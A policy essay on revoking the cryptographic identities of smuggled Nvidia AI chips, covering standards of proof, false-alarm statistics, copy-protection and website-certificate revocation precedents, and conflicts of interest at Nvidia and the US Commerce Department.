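The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked it to impose strict sanctions on Russia. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked* reports that Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, help revoke the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down servers in Moscow and St Petersburg that help computers find domains. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members.

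ICANN refused in March. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off from the domain space*, its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and acted to keep the internet's workings from being politicised. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (internetnews.me, 2022) quotes a more practical objection from the same letter, that ICANN could not revoke the websites' certificates because other organisations had issued them.

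This refusal might reassure a buyer worried about American policy. It would be less reassuring to a government trying to stop smuggling, because a body that stays neutral to keep its members' trust may refuse the orders some of them consider most urgent. ICANN also lacked the authority to impose sanctions, but a treaty could give a chip agency that authority. Members would then have to accept that the agency might use it against them. A state that did not accept this could leave and issue its own certificates, as Russia did for websites after sanctions in 2022.

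Murphy (2022) reports that 36 technology-policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, supported a less centralised response: a shared list of sanctioned domains and addresses that could be blocked. An international body, or BIS, could similarly publish a list of diverted chips and let customers decide whether to reject them. The publisher would not need Nvidia's key, and no state could veto a customer's choice. But customers who preferred cheap computing to compliance could ignore the list.

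Shared control is much better suited to enforcing a future AI treaty than to enforcing today's US export rules. Smuggling a GPU into Shenzhen breaks an American rule that China never accepted, so China would have no reason to help revoke the chip's identity. Other states might also refuse to enforce a US policy they had no part in making. States would have more reason to sign a revocation if the chip's owner had violated a treaty to which they all belonged, for example by hiding the chip from inspectors.

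## How much proof a revocation order should need

A smuggled chip is usually in a locked building abroad, and its owner has good reason to hide it. Whoever orders revocations will therefore have to act on incomplete evidence, or they will almost never act. But if they acted on every suspicion, they would drive customers away from cloud companies that had done nothing wrong.

No law appears to set a standard of proof for revoking a chip's identity. Each candidate authority would probably borrow one from its other work:

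| Standard | What the evidence must establish | Who would normally apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest diversion, even if an innocent explanation is as likely | The vendor, if it chose to set itself a standard |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of diversion | A judge issuing a seizure warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Diversion is more likely than not | A court in most civil cases, or BIS when it seeks a penalty |
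| Clear and convincing evidence | Diversion is highly probable | A court, in the few kinds of civil case that require it |

Only the preponderance standard has an agreed threshold, more than 50%. Lawyers often put clear and convincing evidence at about 75%, but courts tend to avoid percentages. To convict a smuggler, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) noted when announcing charges in a Texas AI smuggling case. That higher standard would be too strict for revocation, which does not send anyone to prison.

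A judge who grants an injunction before trial is only predicting who will win, and the reliability of that prediction depends on how much evidence the judge has seen.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause, but for a temporary denial order it must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation can count as imminent if it will happen soon or if it is very likely. BIS may rely on past conduct, for example by showing that an earlier violation was deliberate and covert rather than a technical slip. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

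The test for a denial order is what a person will do next, whereas revocation depends on whether a particular chip has been diverted. BIS could connect the two by arguing that a smuggler who still has the GPUs will probably resell them, but that would be harder to argue about a company that bought them in good faith. A stricter standard would also do little to protect owners as long as courts cannot check whether BIS has met it, even if *Ralls* entitles some owners to see the unclassified evidence.

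An international body would have to write its own standard of proof, because otherwise each member state would apply its own. If the key needed four of five states to sign, the evidence would have to meet the second strictest of their five standards.

### What a mistake costs

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a chip is diverted, *B* the benefit of revoking a diverted chip's identity, and *H* the harm of revoking a lawful chip's. Revocation does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%.

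For accelerators, the harm is probably larger, because revocation can drive away a lawful cloud company's tenants but barely affects a lab that trains its own models. That favours requiring something close to clear and convincing evidence for a permanent revocation. A government that considers smuggled chips a serious military threat would put a higher value on *B*, but it would have to explain how a revocation that leaves the chips running reduces the threat.

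### What each kind of evidence can prove

Location checks are better at showing that a chip is not in a prohibited place than at showing that it is. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a GPU responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most about 500 kilometres each way, so the GPU cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow response proves much less, because a congested network or an indirect cable route also causes delay.

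An internet address is weaker evidence, since anyone can route traffic through another country. A smuggler in Shenzhen can appear to be in Malaysia, and a lawful Malaysian company that sends its traffic through Hong Kong can look suspicious.

A missed check is a good reason to ask questions but a poor reason to revoke a chip's identity, since the owner may only have switched the chip off for repairs or changed a firewall setting. It is more suspicious if two hundred GPUs from one shipment miss their checks on the same day, though a power cut would have the same effect.

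Customs and sales records show where a shipment was supposed to go. They are useful when they conflict, such as when a broker's invoice lists a warehouse that has no record of the delivery. But a smuggler may have forged them, and even genuine sales records often end with the first buyer. An audit can reveal that hardware is missing if the auditor can tell the real hardware from a substitute.

No one can act on any of this evidence until it is linked to a certificate. The link is usually a serial number, which can be wrong.

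### The Super Micro labels

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and values the servers at billions of dollars.

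*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the group allegedly kept non-working replicas of the servers in warehouses so that compliance staff would think the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed this.

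Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

If the allegation is true, an inspector could have read a genuine serial number in a warehouse in Southeast Asia while the server it belonged to was in China. The inspection record would then have protected the smuggled GPUs from revocation.

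The opposite mistake is also possible, though prosecutors do not allege it. A smuggler could copy the number of a lawful server in Kuala Lumpur onto the label of a smuggled one in Shenzhen. If an informant photographed that label, BIS might order Nvidia to revoke the identities of the GPUs in Kuala Lumpur, and the smuggled GPUs would keep theirs. Even an accurate label identifies only the server, not the GPUs inside it. To find the right certificates, an investigator needs a record of which GPUs the server contains, and that record may be out of date if a technician has replaced one.

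Attestation does not rely on the label. An inspector could switch on the server and have each GPU sign a fresh random number with its own key. A replica could not produce this signature, and a real GPU would also supply its certificate. The inspector should first disconnect the server from outside networks, because a replica might otherwise pass the number to the real GPU in China and return its signature.

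Inspectors cannot easily run the verifier on smuggled GPUs in Shenzhen. But if the smuggler rents out the GPUs, an investigator could pose as a customer, run the verifier and record the certificates. That would identify the chips much more reliably than a photograph of a sticker, though the investigator would still need evidence of where the chips were.

### Why most flagged chips could be lawful

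Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose Nvidia monitors 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them (1%) are diverted. A test that flags 95% of the diverted chips and 2% of the lawful ones would flag 950 diverted chips and 1,980 lawful ones. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has published error rates for such a test.

The test flags 950 diverted chips and 2% of the 99,000 lawful chips, which is 1,980. Only 32% of the 2,930 flagged chips are diverted. If an authority revoked the identity of every flagged chip, about two lawful chips would lose theirs for each diverted one. A single flag might support reasonable suspicion, and perhaps justify a search, but it falls well short of a preponderance of the evidence.

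The result depends heavily on how common diversion is. If 10% of the chips were diverted, 84% of the flagged ones would be. If 0.1% were diverted, the figure would be about 5%. With these error rates, more than about 2% of all monitored chips must be diverted for a flagged chip to be more likely diverted than not. Nobody knows the true share, but it may be low under a programme such as Fleet Intelligence, because smugglers have no reason to enrol their chips.

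A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates, it would flag about 902 of the 950 diverted chips that the first test flagged, and about 40 of the 1,980 lawful ones. About 96% of the chips that failed both tests would be diverted, which should satisfy even the clear and convincing standard. But 98 diverted chips would escape, compared with 50 under one test.

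A second test may add nothing if it shares the first one's faults. Two location checks that use the same congested cable will flag the same lawful chips, so the share of flagged chips that are diverted stays at 32%. Partial overlap also weakens the second test. If half of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always produces a false alarm in the second test too, only about 47% of the chips that fail both are diverted.

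Different kinds of evidence can have the same fault. If an auditor only reads the serial numbers on stickers, the audit and the sales record both depend on the same serial number. An ordering authority should therefore ask what each piece of evidence relies on instead of counting the pieces.

Repeated testing also gives a lawful chip more chances to fail. If the chip had an independent 2% chance of failing each daily check, it would have about a 45% chance of failing at least once in a month. A rule that allowed revocation after any single failure would eventually expose almost every lawful chip to revocation. Requiring several failures in a row would expose fewer, unless the failures had a lasting cause such as a misconfigured network.

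### How copy-protection licences handle revocation

The closest working model comes from film and television. HDCP protects video travelling from a player to a screen, DTCP protects it on home networks, and AACS protects Blu-ray discs. Each licensed device carries secret keys. If pirates extract a device's keys, a licensing body can revoke them so that they stop working with new protected content. The licences that manufacturers sign set out when the body may revoke keys.

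Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (last revised March 2024) allows the licensing body to start a revocation itself. Eligible film and television companies can request one, and manufacturers can request one for their own keys. There are three grounds for revocation: someone has copied a device's keys into another device; the keys are public, lost, stolen or misdirected; or the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent government authority requires it. A manufacturer's breach of contract is not enough on its own.

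AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), which calls revocation "expiration", has similar grounds and adds one that resembles diversion. If a manufacturer reports that it shipped a component to an authorised recipient who never received it, the licensing body must revoke the key as soon as possible, and no further proof is required. But the manufacturer is reporting the loss of its own goods, so there is unlikely to be an innocent owner who objects.

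Most other AACS requests need a sworn affidavit with enough detail for an arbitrator to decide from it alone whether the facts would justify revocation. The licensing body must forward the affidavit to the manufacturer unless its members unanimously find it inadequate on its face. HDCP requires an affidavit from a manufacturer that wants its own keys revoked, and so does DTCP, according to Law Insider's *Request for Revocation Sample Clauses*. Under HDCP, that manufacturer must also cover the licensing body's costs if anyone sues over the revocation. A similar rule for chips would discourage companies from falsely reporting their rivals for smuggling.

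The manufacturer can then object. HDCP gives it 15 business days' notice and requires any objection to include a sworn statement of facts. AACS allows 15 days, followed by a second notice of ten days, and treats continued silence as consent. For DTCP2, the newer version of DTCP, Law Insider reproduces a clause that lets the licensing body, DTLA, shorten the notice period when it thinks circumstances justify this. DTLA dates its latest licences to September 2021 for DTCP and November 2022 for DTCP2.

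If the manufacturer objects under HDCP or AACS, the dispute goes to a single arbitrator. Whoever wants the revocation must prove the grounds by a preponderance of the evidence. Even if everyone met the deadlines, a contested HDCP case could take about four months from the first notice to the decision. The parties to an HDCP case also have a reason not to pursue weak claims, because the loser generally pays the winner's costs, up to $1 million, if clear and convincing evidence supports the winner. However, the licensing body never has to pay anyone's legal fees.

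Under HDCP, a court can order revocation while arbitration continues if waiting would cause substantial and imminent harm. The court needs to find only that the claimant is likely to succeed. Law Insider's *Objections to Revocation Sample Clauses* includes both this wording and another version, undated and probably older, that required the court to determine that the grounds actually existed. The 2024 text therefore seems to make early revocation easier.

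If the arbitrator later finds the revocation unjustified, the HDCP licensing body must reverse it or pay compensation. Compensation is limited to $25 per device and, in total, to the manufacturer's annual fee. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2007) set that fee at $15,000, enough to cover only 600 devices at the full rate.

The licences differ in how they treat government orders. Under AACS, the licensing body need not consult the manufacturer, and it revokes the key in whatever way the order requires. The DTCP2 clause also allows revocation without consent where another part of the licence makes it compulsory, probably for the same reason. Under HDCP, the manufacturer appears to keep its right to notice and objection, but the arbitrator could decide only whether the government had required the revocation, not whether the government's facts were correct.

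If Nvidia copied the AACS rule, a valid BIS order would bypass the affidavit, the notice and the arbitration. The standard of proof would be whatever BIS had used, however low. Even if Nvidia adopted the rest of the AACS procedure, owners would be unprotected whenever a government was involved, which would probably be in most cases.

### Where the comparison fails

Copy-protection licences protect manufacturers but not device owners. A family whose television stops showing new films takes no part in the arbitration. Nvidia is both the manufacturer and the certificate authority, so if it copied the procedure unchanged, nobody would represent the chip's owner. To include the owner, Nvidia would have to notify them, but it may be unable to identify them. Three weeks' notice would also give a smuggler enough time to sell the servers.

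Key copying and chip diversion also require different evidence. An engineer can show that someone has copied a key by finding it in two devices, but cannot prove diversion by examining a smuggled chip's key.

Delay matters less for copy protection than for AI accelerators. Under the 2007 HDCP licence, the licensing body distributes a revocation to film and television companies, which send it out with their content. A few weeks' notice makes little difference to such a slow process, whereas a revoked chip could start failing customers' checks within about a day. The $25 compensation would also need to change, since it is a tiny fraction of the price of a data-centre GPU.

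HDCP and AACS arbitrations are confidential, so it is also hard to tell how well the procedures work. The licences are good evidence that companies will accept sworn requests, notice and an independent decision-maker, but much weaker evidence that the same steps would catch smugglers.

### Should a hold need less proof?

A certificate hold does less harm than a permanent revocation if the authority lifts it quickly, so *H* in the earlier formula is smaller. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence. If wrongly holding a lawful chip does half as much harm as holding a diverted one does good, the threshold falls to about 33%. A single flag in the worked example would almost meet that threshold.

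A hold can also be most useful before the evidence is complete, while smuggled servers are still for sale, because a permanent revocation four months later would come too late.

An innocent owner can sometimes clear up the matter in minutes. A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, so a Malaysian company could run a new location check from a server close to its data centre. If the chip answered quickly enough, the authority could lift the hold the same day. This would not help a company accused of renting chips to a forbidden customer, because the chips' location is not in question.

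One objection to a lower standard for temporary holds is that an owner may lose tenants for good. An authority that could obtain holds easily might also keep renewing them instead of gathering the evidence for permanent revocation. This is a realistic worry because BIS can renew a temporary denial order.

A lower standard of proof for holds is reasonable if the hold expires soon and cannot be renewed on the same evidence. The authority should need specific facts from at least two sources that do not depend on the same record. A missed check plus a suspicious invoice might be enough, but five missed checks alone would not be. The 14-day limit suggested earlier for holds that await a judge would give most owners time to reply.

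Permanent revocation should then require clear and convincing evidence. Some chips that were probably diverted would regain good status when the hold expired, because the authority could show only a 60% chance of diversion. This drawback is real but modest, since many of those chips would have kept running anyway.

### Batches and single chips

Smugglers often move many chips together, so evidence about one can be strong evidence about the others. If a false invoice covers two hundred GPUs, it would be odd to demand a separate investigation of each.

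Evidence about a shipment becomes less reliable as its contents disperse. A broker might send 150 of a shipment's 200 GPUs to China and sell the other 50 to a lawful company in Singapore. If an authority revoked all 200 identities, it could truthfully say that any chip chosen at random was 75% likely to have been diverted, but it would certainly harm the company in Singapore.

Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose they pick 20 of the 200 and find that all 20 are missing from the warehouse. If 20 of the 200 were still there, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be about 11%. The sample would be strong evidence that most of the shipment had left, but not that all of it had. It also would not show whether the missing chips were in Shenzhen or in a lawful data centre nearby.

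Copy-protection licences have special terms for group revocations. Under CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025), which covers pay-television equipment, the licensing body can cancel the registration of a whole type of device and later reverse the decision. AACS warns manufacturers that revoking a key used in several products may affect all of them, and gives them extra time to replace a shared key in products already sold. The same caution should apply to revoking an accelerator's shared model or provisioner certificates.

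A hold on a whole shipment is easier to justify than a permanent revocation. It can cover every device certificate in the shipment while investigators find out where the chips went, and the company in Singapore can ask to have its 50 GPUs removed from the list. A permanent order should name each device certificate and give the evidence connecting that GPU to the diversion. One invoice could support many entries, but only where investigators had also ruled out a lawful resale.

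## Whose interests distort the decision

A standard of proof does little good if the authority doesn't want to find proof. Nvidia earns its money from the companies it would have to investigate, and the US government takes a share of some chip sales. Either might revoke too few identities when a valuable customer is at fault, or revoke more than is justified when doing so serves some other purpose.

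### Why a vendor might look away

Suppose Nvidia suspects that a cloud company has sent 200 GPUs to China, and expects to lose $250 million in profit from the company's future orders if it revokes the GPUs' identities. If Nvidia sees a 10% chance that the government will learn it ignored the evidence, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion for revocation to be the cheaper choice. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because Nvidia would lose the profit soon and might never face the penalty.

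Other customers would also notice a revocation. Even a data-centre owner in Jakarta who complied with export rules might prefer a vendor that had never revoked a customer's chips because of a suspected export violation.

Revocation is also awkward for Nvidia because it suggests that the company's own screening failed. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, explained the legal risk in a letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Many US export rules depend on what the exporter knew, and BIS warns that a company that proceeds despite an unexplained "red flag" may count as having known. BIS also treats deliberately ignoring evidence as an aggravating factor. Even so, a company may prefer to leave its suspicions unrecorded rather than issue a revocation that anyone can look up.

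Warren also points out in the letter of 1 June 2026 that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner more than two months after prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with smuggling. The indictment did not charge the company itself, which gave Nvidia a defensible reason to keep the partnership, but Nvidia might not have been as patient with a small broker.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

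On 17 May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that a system weighing nearly two tons is hard to smuggle, and that customers monitor themselves because they want to keep buying (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Warren's letter cites a similar denial from November 2025 and lists Justice Department cases involving $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and about $510 million in servers.

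NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang first publicly acknowledged the smuggling when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

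Huang knew of the investigation when he made his first denial, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed before the second. An investigation does not prove diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting chips, and he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

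Revocation might have narrowed a gap in the no-sell list. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. Refusing to sell to a company does not stop such transfers, but a certificate hold applies to a chip regardless of who supplied it. Nvidia does not appear to have put any of Megaspeed's chips on hold. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies, though he leaves the question of what Nvidia knew to investigators.

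Estimates of how much Nvidia would lose by acting vary widely. Culper Research, whose report Warren cites, alleges that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through smuggling. But Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's shares fall. Huang had said in April 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

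### Lobbying, and a private admission

Nvidia has also tried to influence the rules it would have to enforce. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on all its lobbying in the first three months of 2026. The bills it named included the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, and the Remote Access Security Act. The disclosure form does not require companies to say whether they support or oppose a bill.

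In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

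Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and he says Nvidia never put the assurance in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two positions might be compatible, since the association also speaks for other chip makers, whose products may be harder to track. But Nvidia was closely involved in the association. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct its nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort to preserve sales to China.

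Outsiders depend on the vendor to tell them what is technically possible in a revocation. If Nvidia told BIS that it could not match a batch of smuggled servers to their certificates, BIS would need its own engineers to check the claim.

### Why a vendor might revoke too much

Nvidia could also use revocation for purposes unrelated to smuggling, although there is no public sign that it has. For example, if a cloud company withheld $5 million because some servers arrived faulty, Nvidia could put the company's chips on hold until it paid. Nvidia would be more tempted to do this if it had also helped finance the data centre.

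Resale gives Nvidia another conflict of interest. After the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, thousands of Nvidia's recent B300 GPUs went up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Stan (2026) describes this market in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia could lose the sale of a new chip each time a B300 is resold. If it treated any unexplained change of owner as a sign of diversion, it could make resold chips hard to rent out while appearing to enforce the law.

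A vendor may also overreact to please a regulator. In early November 2026, before the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit and said US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology.

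After 19 November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further and told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms, Stan writes, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The US rule applies only when significant computing power is involved, so the sellers seem to be refusing some business that it allows. Their caution makes sense, because a seller gives up one order by refusing but risks its export privileges by guessing wrong. Nvidia would face a similar choice over revocation, except that the chip's owner would bear most of the loss.

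### How website certificate authorities treat paying customers

Nobody has a record of how chip vendors handle revocation for diversion, but there is a public record for website certificate authorities, which must also sometimes revoke the certificates of paying customers. An industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, sets deadlines for these revocations so that the authorities cannot just wait.

Until 2018 the rules gave a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate after identifying any of 15 problems. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) kept that deadline for the most critical problems and allowed five days for many others, because customers who could not replace a certificate in time might suffer undue harm. Under *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, an authority has 24 hours if its check of who controls a domain proves unreliable, and up to five days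 if a key does not meet the technical requirements. DigiCert (2025) still described both deadlines in August 2025.

Authorities have missed even the five-day deadline. In May 2024 DigiCert reported that it would not revoke all the certificates affected by an earlier error in that time. In July it missed the 24-hour deadline, in the episode that led to the Utah court order. According to Rowley's report, DigiCert had been rejecting every request for more time, but once it decided that exceptional cases could wait, customers began reporting exceptional circumstances in large numbers. Its staff could not review them all, so it gave every customer who had not yet replaced their certificates until 3 August. DigiCert later said that most customers probably had not qualified for a delay.

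DigiCert's delay in revoking certificates could have come from a wish to keep its customers happy or from honest worry about hospitals and payment systems. The team that decides which authorities Google's Chrome browser trusts agreed that some customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure. The team also told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions, and that this delay alone would not lead to punishment.

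Google punishes certificate authorities for repeated failures. On 27 June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Only hours before the announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described Entrust's problems with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and others. DigiCert (2024), a competitor that stood to gain Entrust's customers, reports that Entrust had admitted issuing more than 26,000 faulty certificates.

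Google designed the penalty to fall mainly on Entrust. Chrome still accepted certificates that Entrust had issued before 12 November 2024, so website owners had until those expired to find another supplier. A company could also set its own computers to keep trusting Entrust.

### Who could discipline a chip vendor

Browsers can punish certificate authorities because almost all visitors reach websites through browsers, and because a website can buy an equivalent certificate from another authority. Accelerators have no such intermediary. A verifier that stopped trusting Nvidia's root certificate would reject every Nvidia chip, and the chips' owners could not get replacement identities from AMD.

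The companies closest to the browsers' position are large cloud providers and the makers of independent verifiers, such as Intel. They could copy the Entrust penalty by refusing only Nvidia chips made after a certain date, but many could hardly do without Nvidia's newest products. Some, such as Google and Amazon, also design competing accelerators, so Nvidia could reasonably suspect their motives.

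A faulty website certificate may endanger a browser's users, but a company that rents a smuggled GPU is usually safe because the chip is genuine. Cloud providers and their tenants therefore have good reason to punish Nvidia for revoking too many identities but, unlike browser makers, little reason to object when it revokes too few.

That leaves governments to act when Nvidia does too little. BIS can withhold licences that Nvidia needs, and Congress can demand documents and testimony. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, its Republican chair, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Congress acts slowly. The hearing came about two years after Huang learned of the Megaspeed investigation.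 BIS is better placed to supervise Nvidia day to day, provided the government's own interests do not interfere.

### The government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there, with 25% going to the government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export-control law forbids fees for licence applications, so both arrangements drew legal criticism. In January 2026 the administration turned the 25% share into an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

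If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s in China under these terms, the U.S. government receives about $250 million, but it receives nothing from smuggled chips. The arrangement could therefore encourage BIS to revoke the identities of smuggled chips, since buyers might then turn to licensed ones. The incentive reverses if a large Chinese company buys licensed H200s and also rents smuggled Blackwells. Revoking the Blackwells' identities might lead the company, or Beijing, to cancel the H200 orders that bring in the revenue.

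The rules have also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and in July it promised to grant licences. In May 2025 Trump decided to cancel the Biden administration's diffusion rules, which were meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries. In November 2026, according to McGuire, the administration began to require licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Each change may have had good reasons, but if BIS had ordered holds on smuggled H20s in May 2025, it would have faced pressure to lift them by August, when the same model had become a source of revenue.

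Trade talks create a more direct conflict of interest. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That November, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi, BIS suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by them. If the government can trade away a whole rule, it can also offer to lift the hold on one company's GPUs. It could also threaten new holds as leverage, whatever the evidence about the chips.

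Lutnick's department includes BIS, and his contacts with Nvidia have drawn scrutiny. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Lutnick. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. It also reports that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Law360 reports in *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* that senior Democrats in both chambers are investigating the administration's dealings with the company.

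None of this proves that BIS has spared Nvidia or its customers. The administration also issued the November rule, which caused Nvidia's customers to lose some of their Chinese business. Nash notes in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. But an owner whose chips BIS had put on hold could fairly ask whether a better-connected company would have been treated the same way.

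Other governments would bring their own interests to an international body. A country that hosts data centres may want to protect the investment. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support its own suppliers, so it might welcome mistaken revocations that made buyers distrust Nvidia.

### Remedies

Deadlines work best when the facts are clear. Once an ordering authority has decided, Nvidia could reasonably have 24 hours to sign a revocation or lift a hold. But nobody can promise to establish within a day whether a broker in Singapore lied. At that stage, a useful deadline would require the authority to either place a hold or refuse in writing within five days of receiving a documented report of diversion. That would prevent it from protecting a valued customer by ignoring the report.

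DigiCert's delays suggest that customers will plead for exceptions unless the terms are settled in advance. *Feasibility of a binding commitment to revoke before issuance* (Hollebeek, 2024) raised the idea that website owners commit to timely revocation before they receive a certificate. Nvidia could ask the same of its first buyers, but not of people who later buy the chips from them.

Publishing reasons would help against both kinds of bias. Outsiders could question DigiCert's decisions because the industry expects certificate authorities to report such failures in public. But a cloud company that breaks a limit it heard about only from a salesperson has no written rule to appeal to. Each chip revocation should be published with its reason, such as diversion or a stolen key, and the export rule that applied when the chip was shipped. If BIS later lifted a hold because of a trade deal, it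 would then have to say so or publish a false reason.

Published revocations leave out the cases where an authority decided to do nothing, so Nvidia and BIS should also report how many requests they refused and how long they took to decide. They could delay publishing details that would expose an informant or warn a smuggler.

Outside auditors could examine those refusals. Warren asked Nvidia whether its board had ever used external auditors to evaluate its export compliance. The changes that Huang described to the Senate are mostly internal: a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, a new board committee, and a security chief who reports directly to him. Those people depend on Nvidia for their jobs. An auditor whom Nvidia chooses and pays would also depend on the company, though less, so BIS or a court should approve the appointment. An inspector general or a congressional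 auditor with access to secret evidence could review BIS's decisions. In both cases the auditor should compare how the authority treated large and small customers on similar evidence.

Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward for reporting chip smuggling could outweigh an employee's fear of losing a job. Revoking a certificate produces no fine, so the reward would have to come from penalties for the underlying violation. It should also depend on proof, to discourage false reports about rivals. The reward would not help an employee who saw Nvidia revoke a lawful company's chips over an unpaid bill. That employee would at least need protection from dismissal.

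Protecting Nvidia from liability is the riskiest remedy. If Nvidia could never be sued for revoking an identity, it would have less reason to hesitate over a smuggler, but also less reason to be careful with everyone else. Congress could protect only temporary holds that Nvidia places in good faith, on specific evidence, for suspected diversion. It could also withdraw the protection if Nvidia learned of a mistake and failed to restore the chip promptly. Holds over payment or resale would not be protected.

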